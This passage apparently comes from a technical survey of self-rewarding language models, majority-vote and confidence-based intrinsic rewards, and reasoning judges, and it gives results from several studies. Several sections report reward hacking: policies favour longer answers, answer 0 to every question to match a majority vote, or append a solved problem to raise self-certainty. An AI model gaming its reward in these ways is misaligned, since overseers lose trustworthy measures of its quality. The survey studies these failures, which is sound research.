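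Most of the improvement in judging came before the self-rewarding loop began. Training on the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by another three. The test set contained 541 examples. If each example is a single answer, they form roughly 500 pairs, and each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The three-point gain is plausibly real, since other measures of agreement also rose, but it is small.

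### The hope and the worry

A preference model trained on human comparisons doesn't improve as the policy does, so the quality of those comparisons limits it. Yuan and colleagues hoped to remove this limit by having the model judge its own answers. If a model gets better at judging as it gets better at following instructions, each round supplies better labels for the next, and human ability no longer sets the limit. The rise in agreement with people fits this idea, because the later rounds included no new judging examples. But agreement with people can't show that a judge has become better than they are, since a superhuman judge would sometimes have to disagree with them. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in practice.

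The judge's errors may also carry over from one round to the next. A judge that overrates long answers trains a policy that writes longer ones, and the same model, now more biased toward length, scores the next round. The KL penalty offers less protection here than in a single run because later versions of the method measure drift from the previous round's model rather than the original. The penalty therefore limits the change in each round but not the total change. If the judge overrates one kind of answer by 0.1 points in every round and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes such answers 2.7 times as likely, relative to equally good ones, after one round and 20 times as likely after three.

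### Tests on smaller models

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They also reported a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
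| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the win rate corrected for length rose only in the first round and then lost most of that gain. The apparent progress after the first round therefore came from longer answers.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the model's written scores with its implicit reward, $\beta\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, which comes from DPO's equations and is high for answers that training has made more likely. Both measure the model's preferences, so if self-rewarding worked as intended, they should mostly rank the same answer higher. In Mistral-7B they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in all three rounds, about the rate expected by chance.

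If either the written score or the implicit reward is random, the two will disagree half the time however good the other is, so a disagreement rate of 50% doesn't mean that both are useless. On RewardBench, a public test of preference judgements, this model's written scores were right only about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better. The written score, which was used to choose the training pairs, was therefore probably the faulty one. Disagreement was almost as common on pairs that the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually reproduces the labels of such pairs, so the new judge's written scores contradicted the old judge's labels about half the time.

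*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that, in models of about 7 billion parameters, written self-scoring lowered average accuracy from the first round. The test questions covered science, common sense and mathematics, and longer answers earned no extra credit. Switching to the implicit reward helped only the stronger model, Llama-3, whose average went from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Llama-2's average fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%.

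Longer training made models worse even where the first rounds had improved them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared written self-scoring with DICE, its own method, which uses a corrected implicit reward. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Reward | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
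| Zephyr-7B | Written score | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written score | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |

The third round lowered all four results, and Llama-3-8B with written scores ended up worse than before any self-rewarding. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed, but they did not test this. Both models had already been trained with DPO on an outside dataset, so their third round is comparable to a fourth iteration in the original experiment, which stopped at three.

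### Correcting the implicit reward

DICE starts from a model trained with DPO on existing preference data. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, its implicit DPO reward ranks them, and the best and worst form a pair for the next round of training. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, this reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate preference model trained on the same data.

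The formulas show why the reward needs correcting. DICE computes the reward in each round from the latest policy $\pi_t$ and the one before it, $\pi_{t-1}$. If the next round fits this reward exactly with the same $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

The model repeats its previous change. If training on the original data multiplied the ratio of long to short answers by 1.5, the next round multiplies it by 1.5 again. Actual training differs from this ideal case because DPO uses only the order of the rewards and the model generalises from a limited sample. Still, the reward adds no new information about which changes were good.

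Chen and colleagues therefore supplement the model's judgments with a length penalty and pairs from the original preference data. They subtract $\alpha$ points from an answer's score for each character, and choose $\alpha$ so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. Without this penalty, the preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. The original pairs made up half the training data for Zephyr-7B and a tenth for Llama-3-8B.

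Most of the improvement in the first round came from the length penalty. Training Zephyr-7B only on its own pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. Adding the original data brought it to 19.0%. Neither correction prevented the decline in the third round.

### Using disagreement to find doubtful labels

CREAM compares the judgements of two successive models. Wang and colleagues argue that when two answers are about equally good, the current model and its predecessor will often rank them differently, so disagreement is a sign that the label is mostly noise. Both models rank the same five answers by implicit reward. Five answers form ten pairs, and if the models agree on the order of eight of them, the consistency rate $C$ for that prompt is 0.8. The method averages $C$ over all prompts and trains with

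$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

This is the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI, with $C$ in place of the judge's probability. At $C=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.4 points, so training doesn't push the two answers further apart than that. A value below 0.5 would make training favour the answer that the model ranked last. The algorithm uses one average for the whole round, so it weakens every label equally, regardless of how doubtful each pair is.

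After two rounds, Llama-3's average accuracy was 83.4% with CREAM and 80.7% without it. Llama-2's was 50.5% with CREAM and 40.1% without it, but it reached 59.4% with labels from an external reward model and the tasks' answer keys. Llama-3's consistency rate rose from 0.73 to 0.92, yet the method's accuracy at ranking answers did not exceed about 70%. Two successive models share most of their weights and training, so their rankings can match even when both are wrong.

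Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR, instead trains the written judgement and the implicit reward to agree. At each training step, both give a probability that the first answer is better. If one of them gives either answer a probability of at least 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. For example, if the implicit reward gives 0.8 and the written judgement gives 0.55, the loss moves the judgement towards 0.8 and doesn't change the implicit reward. DPO uses a pair only when both favour the same answer.

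SCIR averages the written judgement over two prompt wordings and both orders of the answers, and it penalises length to reduce the known bias toward longer answers. Three rounds of SCIR raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary self-rewarding. The weaker Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, although its answers also doubled in length. Pairs on which the two readings agreed were labelled correctly more often than pairs chosen by either reading alone. The method can't catch an error that both readings share, so it still needs the separate length penalty.

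Neither remedy trains the model on examples of good judgements. Meta-Rewarding (2024) targets this gap by having the same model also act as a "meta-judge", which evaluates the model's own written judgements to improve its judging as well as its answers. The meta-judge can share the judge's blind spots, because it is the same model.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding can succeed. Their reward is not a written judgement but the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Under the KL-penalised objective, with the previous model as the reference, the best policy is

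$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. For example, a model might be unsure of the capital of Turkey.

| Answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| Ankara | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Izmir | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

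The model ends up giving a wrong answer a probability close to 1. This counts as success under the theorem, which concerns the probability that the final model gives to its own most likely answer, $y_T^*$, regardless of whether that answer is correct.

The mathematical difficulty is that a model learns from a limited sample. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 tokens, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a small sample will rarely contain it. Fu and colleagues measure this with $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer. They prove that with $n$ samples, some problems leave any single-round method with a failure rate of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. For $T$ rounds with $n$ new samples each, they prove an upper limit on $\epsilon_T$,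 the share of prompts on which the final model's confidence in its top answer is still no higher than $1-\delta$:

$$\epsilon_T\lesssim\frac{U+V_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad U=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\qquad V_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

The limit shrinks as $n$ grows, and $V_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds make up for a poor starting model.

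The proof assumes that the model class contains the best policy for the objective and that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. It also assumes that the minimum confidence $c$ and the margin $\gamma$ are both above zero. Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

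The assumption about $c$ weakens the conclusion. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and $V_T$ is at most $U$, so additional rounds can reduce this limit by at most half. A poor starting model makes $c$ small and $U$ large, and additional rounds don't reduce $U$. With $c$ at 1 in 38,000, a margin of 0.1 and $\delta=0.5$, the limit falls below 100% only with more than about 15 million samples per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

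The theorem also doesn't describe the loop that Yuan and colleagues built. Their model grades answers in writing and can give its own most likely answer two points out of five, whereas log-probability always ranks that answer first. The later declines in win rate don't contradict the theorem, because a model can grow more confident while its answers get worse.

### Self-judging in stronger models

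Self-rewarding worked best with the most capable starting models. Llama 2 70B's raw win rate rose over two rounds. In the CREAM experiments, Llama-3 stayed at roughly the same level while Llama-2 declined. Mistral-7B gained less than its instruction-tuned version. All of these models are much less capable than current ones. Anthropic used a form of the same loop when it trained on Claude's own rankings, but it did not report in its announcement what those rankings contributed.

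A stronger policy's answers are also harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues found that many answers scored 4, and they discarded some of those examples to balance their judging data. Chen and colleagues suspect that scores from 0 to 5 were too coarse to separate good answers, which would explain why written scoring helped Llama-3-8B so little. If nearly all of a model's answers earn 4 or 5 points, the gap between best and worst is small, and noise in the scoring determines more of the labels.

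## Majority vote and confidence as rewards

When a problem has a short final answer, such as a number, a program can extract the answer from each of the model's solutions and treat the most common one as correct, so the model doesn't have to grade its own work in writing. Other intrinsic rewards depend on how confident the model is about each word it writes.

### The most common answer as the answer key

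*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program finds the most common final answer. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that end in that answer and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions, of which five end in 12, two in 10 and one in 15. The mean reward is 5/8 (0.625), so each solution ending in 12 gets an advantage of +0.375 and each of the others gets −0.625. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, giving +0.77 and −1.29. The advantages would be the same even if the correct answer were 10.

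The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
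| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes worked almost as well as training it on the true answers to the same problems. Training on one benchmark also improved the model's results on the others.

Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. A model limited mainly by mathematical ability should do much better on the easy ones. On the easiest problems, training raised accuracy to 71.2% and cut the average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072, so the model apparently learned to stop rambling and give an answer. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, which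 is another reason not to attribute the whole gain to the vote.

Zuo and colleagues also asked why the method worked on AIME, where the majority vote was often wrong. At the start of training, the most common answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and a wrong answer still correctly gets 0 if it differs from a wrong majority answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The 92% is less impressive given that the model solved about 13% of these problems, so giving every solution 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The policy learns which answer to favour from the solutions that get 1 point, and on 63% of the problems those solutions were wrong.

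*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward and studies whether a model can keep improving this way. The labels come from a new vote with the latest policy at every step, so they can get better or worse as the policy does.

### Confidence in each word

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed this requirement with a method called Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

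$$r_{\mathrm{SC}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\left(|V|\,\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. GRPO uses this score instead of a correctness reward.

Entropy rewards are similar. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, so these methods reward the negative of its average:

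$$r_H(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The two measures can disagree, as a vocabulary of four tokens shows.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

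The model is more confident in the second row than in the third if we measure confidence by entropy, but less confident if we measure it by self-certainty. In the third row, the model splits most of the probability between two tokens and gives the others almost none. Raising self-certainty therefore doesn't always make the most likely token more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The last two benchmarks test code.

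| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model trained with self-certainty as its reward did slightly worse on mathematics than the model trained with the answer key, but better on code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty encourages the model to write reasoning that it can follow more easily. The self-certainty model made its gains in mathematics within ten training steps, when it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final results. The model trained with the answer key was behind at that point, at 75.8% and 59.6%, but kept improving.

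The researchers also compared a scorer that changes with the policy to a fixed copy of the original model. Around step 100, the policy trained with the fixed scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen with the changing scorer in their runs. But its standard shifts with the policy, so scores from different points in training aren't directly comparable.

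*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into certainty-based ones, such as self-certainty and entropy, and ensemble-based ones, which compare several answers. The probability of the whole answer is another certainty-based reward. EMPO, an ensemble-based method, rewards each answer with the fraction of answers in the group that share its meaning, so the eight solutions above would earn 0.625, 0.25 or 0.125. FactTune-MC similarly uses agreement to score its confidence in claims.

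He et al. contrast all of these with external rewards, which come from unlabelled text or from tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can be rewarded for predicting the next words of a document or for writing a proof that a proof checker accepts.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

None of the intrinsic rewards depends on knowing which answer is right. They can still raise accuracy because a model's most common answer is often more reliable than a single sample. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes the model give it more often. He et al. call this sharpening.

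For the majority vote, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective has a simple form. If the most common answer has probability $p$, one fully optimised round raises it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

and reduces the probability of every other answer in proportion. The table applies this with $\beta=1$ to four invented problems and assumes that the vote always finds the model's most likely answer.

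| Problem | Most likely answer | Correct before training | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| B | Correct, 40% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| C | Wrong, 45% | 30% | 17% | 0% |
| D | Wrong, 25% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Average | | 35% | 42% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, even though the model can no longer solve problems C and D. If the most common answer to problem B had also been wrong, with a probability of 45%, the average would have fallen to 25%. The reward would be equally high in both cases, because all the solutions to each problem would agree.

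He et al. prove that a policy trained on majority votes ends up giving only the answer that was initially most likely, provided that this answer stays the most likely and its probability rises with every update. The odds against it are multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update. This rate assumes that each update is fully optimised, whereas real training takes one gradient step and makes only part of that change. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, and adds that reward hacking follows whenever the most likely answer is wrong. The other intrinsic rewards also favour sharper distributions, although self-certainty needs a separate argument because it doesn't always rank more likely answers higher.

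He and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with the average log-probability of its own tokens as the reward. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it already gave.

Sharpening one problem at a time cannot explain all of the improvement, though. In the table of invented problems, accuracy can't exceed the share of problems the vote got right at the start. Yet He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems, while single answers from the model trained on majority votes were right 68.1% of the time. (They describe the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the earlier result for AMC.) The most common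 answer must therefore have changed on some problems, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

Training on one problem can change a model's answer to another. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained a separate model on each. Every model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These two were favourable cases, because the model had also learned to solve them when trained on them directly. Still, the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, so the models must have learned something general from the six problems, such as how to finish a calculation.

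### Early gains and later collapse

Training with majority vote as the reward can eventually lower accuracy. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, using a majority vote among eight solutions as the reward. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched or outperformed one trained with the answer key. Later in training, its solutions increasingly agreed with each other while its accuracy fell.

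In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions after 846 steps of training on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula, then answered 0 again. Every solution gave the same answer, so each matched the majority and earned the full reward.

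He et al. tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of solutions, and nearly every setting eventually made the policy worse. Combining the most stable settings let training run for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before it collapsed. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The penalty can't stop the majority vote from changing with the policy and rewarding whichever answer the policy now produces most often.

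Sampling more solutions also made the collapse come sooner. With 32 solutions per problem, the policy collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it did not collapse during the whole pass through the data. A larger vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first wins the vote 65% of the time with three samples, 71% with seven and about 87% with 31. With few samples, the less common answer sometimes wins and gets the reward, which slows the sharpening.

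The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty got worse most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because the probabilities of all its tokens are multiplied together and each extra token lowers the reward. Rewarding low average entropy or a high average log-probability led to repetition. If an answer has an average entropy of 0.5, adding an equally long stretch of perfectly predictable text cuts the average to 0.25.

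Self-certainty was the most stable reward. Changing the number of solutions or the batch size had little effect, and in the tests with different numbers of solutions the policy neither collapsed nor improved much. He et al. think this is because self-certainty compares the whole distribution over tokens with a uniform one, and so pushes the policy less directly towards the most likely answer. Zhao et al.'s results look better, but nearly all of their gain in mathematics came within ten steps, so the two studies are compatible.

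### Predicting how long a model will last

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on majority votes. In experiments by He and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with supervised fine-tuning lasted longer. Among small Qwen models, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while the base model's share fell almost to zero by step 200.

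The Model Collapse Step is a test based on this difference. It measures the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards from the true answer key. Under aggressive settings that speed up the collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with an answer key, and it predicted the gains better than pass@k, which measures how often at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

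The test as defined requires an answer key, because its 1% threshold compares the rewards with true answers. He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers, but this applies only to the training. The evidence also comes from only seven models, and the larger model in a family often collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, so an early collapse doesn't always mean that a model is less capable.

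### How collapse spreads between problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in three repetitions with different random samples. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

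*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the parameters problems share explain why a larger set of problems would be more dangerous, and why a model would end up giving the same answer to every problem. Some changes to a network affect the answer to one problem, while others push every answer in the same direction, such as toward 0. Sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain either effect.

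In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. Let $p_i$ be the probability of + on problem $i$ and $z_i=\log\left(p_i/(1-p_i)\right)$. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem from its own votes is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which favours whichever answer is already ahead. The full change is

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

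where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared direction, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it becomes slower as $N$ grows because training visits each problem less often. The second term collects the push from every problem, so its speed doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose half the problems favour + with a probability of 62% and half favour − equally strongly. Their pushes on the shared direction cancel, so it stays still. Then random sampling gives + a few extra wins, and every problem moves slightly towards +. The probability of + rises from 62% to 63% in the first half and from 38% to 39% in the second. The first half now pushes harder towards + and the second half pushes less hard towards −, so the imbalance grows. This continues while the probability of the favoured answer is below about 79%.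 Above that, the favoured answer is already so likely that a further shift has less effect, and the imbalance shrinks.

Whether the model collapses depends on which happens first. In a small set, each problem becomes confident quickly and holds on to its own answer. In a large one, the problems stay undecided for longer, which gives the shared direction time to carry them all to the same answer. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

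$$N_c\simeq\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\log\left(F^*/F(a)\right)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance, $a$ is the initial confidence, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 540. The initial favourite was correct on 80% of problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% in a set smaller than the critical number and fell to 50% in a larger one, even though the majority-vote reward rose in both.

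Ding then tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The network read six digits and predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with the correct answers, then with majority votes alone. It often ended up giving the same answer to every input, especially when there were more training problems or the starting model was less confident.

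To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network on each input twice, the second time with the two halves exchanged, and subtracted one output from the other. Any change that pushes both outputs equally then cancels out. This version never collapsed. The design partly guarantees this, because exchanging the halves must now reverse the answer, so the network can't answer + to everything. The stronger evidence is that collapse returned when Ding added the shared direction back, and became more common as the size of that addition increased, until it happened in nearly every run.

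The same fix is hard to apply to a language model, since most questions have no exchange that reliably reverses the answer. Ding didn't test a pre-trained language model, and the theory couldn't reliably predict which small networks would fail. The best predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The experiments therefore support shared changes as a cause of collapse, but they don't establish how many problems would be safe for a real model.

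### Remedies and remaining uses

Ding also tried a reward for variety across problems, which adds points when the answers to a batch are balanced between + and −. In the simplest model, this prevented the collapse and preserved accuracy. The Transformer stopped giving the same answer to everything but settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Real problems also don't always have balanced answers.

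Several other proposals change how the vote becomes a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions. It also labels some answers as wrong, so that the policy can rule them out without being rewarded for a weakly supported answer. It describes an earlier method, RESTRAIN, that gives partial weight to several answers and penalises low-confidence responses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting keeps only the winning answer. A 5–3 vote and a 5–1–1–1 vote therefore produce the same rewards, although the second has no strong alternative. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how the label's reliability varies between prompts when a model draws a limited number of samples. Methods like these can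 treat close votes more cautiously, but a wrong answer with overwhelming support still looks like a reliable label.

Correcting a popular wrong answer requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, which can keep a popular wrong one from being used as the label. He et al. tried a simpler check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then checked it against the rules of the puzzle. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this worked much better than an entropy reward. About 200 steps into training, the rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited mistakes in the checking, but their accuracy then recovered. He et al. classify the reward as external because checking the arithmetic is easier than finding the expression.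 But the same language model did the checking, and the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

Intrinsic rewards remain most useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions with short answers. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then stayed level. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was wrong on almost all of them also improved results on both competitions. However, the model became more certain of its wrong answers to those 32 problems, so the gain elsewhere doesn't make those answers reliable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. For larger training sets, accuracy on a separate set of problems with known answers can show when to stop,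 since the majority-vote reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

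## Judges that reason before they score

A judge that works through a solution before scoring it may find a mistake that a majority vote would reward. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues call such a judge a generative reward model. It writes a critique, and the reward comes from that text. The usual preference model, which writes nothing, is called discriminative. With the same base model, a generative reward model is usually better at picking the best of several solutions, but it is slower because it has to write a critique before every score.

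Some prompted judges that supplied preference labels for RLAIF also reasoned before choosing. More recent work trains judges to reason well about other models' answers.

### Training a judge on judgements with known answers

If a solution is already known to be right or wrong, a judge's verdict on it can be checked. The verifiable rewards that train models to solve mathematics problems can therefore also train models to grade solutions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called RLLM, which trains a judge by reinforcement learning, then uses the judge's scores to train a policy.

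The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of difficult problems, and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each solution correct or incorrect. The researchers kept 18,774 examples, balanced so that a judge could not do well by always giving the more common verdict. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the verdict matched GPT-OSS-120B's mark and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. This training raised the judge's accuracy on held-out solutions by about ten points, but it can also teach the judge to repeat GPT-OSS-120B's marking mistakes.

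An exact match is a harsh standard when scores have many levels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to give scores from 0 to 9 and gave partial credit for near misses. If $s$ is the correct score and $\hat s$ the judge's, the reward is

$$r=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gives 6 when the correct score is 7 earns a reward of 0.99, and one that gives 0 when the correct score is 9 earns 0. An invalid score earns −1.

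### Scoring one answer, a pair or a list

For mathematics, RLLM's judge scores each of the policy's answers separately, as in direct-RLAIF. For open-ended requests, where "correct" has no clear meaning, the judge can read two answers together and score both. Each of the $n$ answers in a group then meets every other answer twice, once in each order to reduce position bias, and its reward is the average:

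$$r_i=\frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\left[s_i(y_i,y_j)+s_i(y_j,y_i)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score that answer $y_i$ receives in that comparison. Eight answers form 28 pairs and need 56 judgements, compared with eight when the judge scores them separately. A version that needs fewer judgements picks one answer at random and compares the other seven only with that one. In listwise scoring, the judge reads three or more answers at a time.

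Aggarwal and colleagues compared these options using Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge, without training it to judge. GPT-4o chose the winners on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4.1 chose them on Arena-Hard.

| What the judge scores | Sets to score for eight answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
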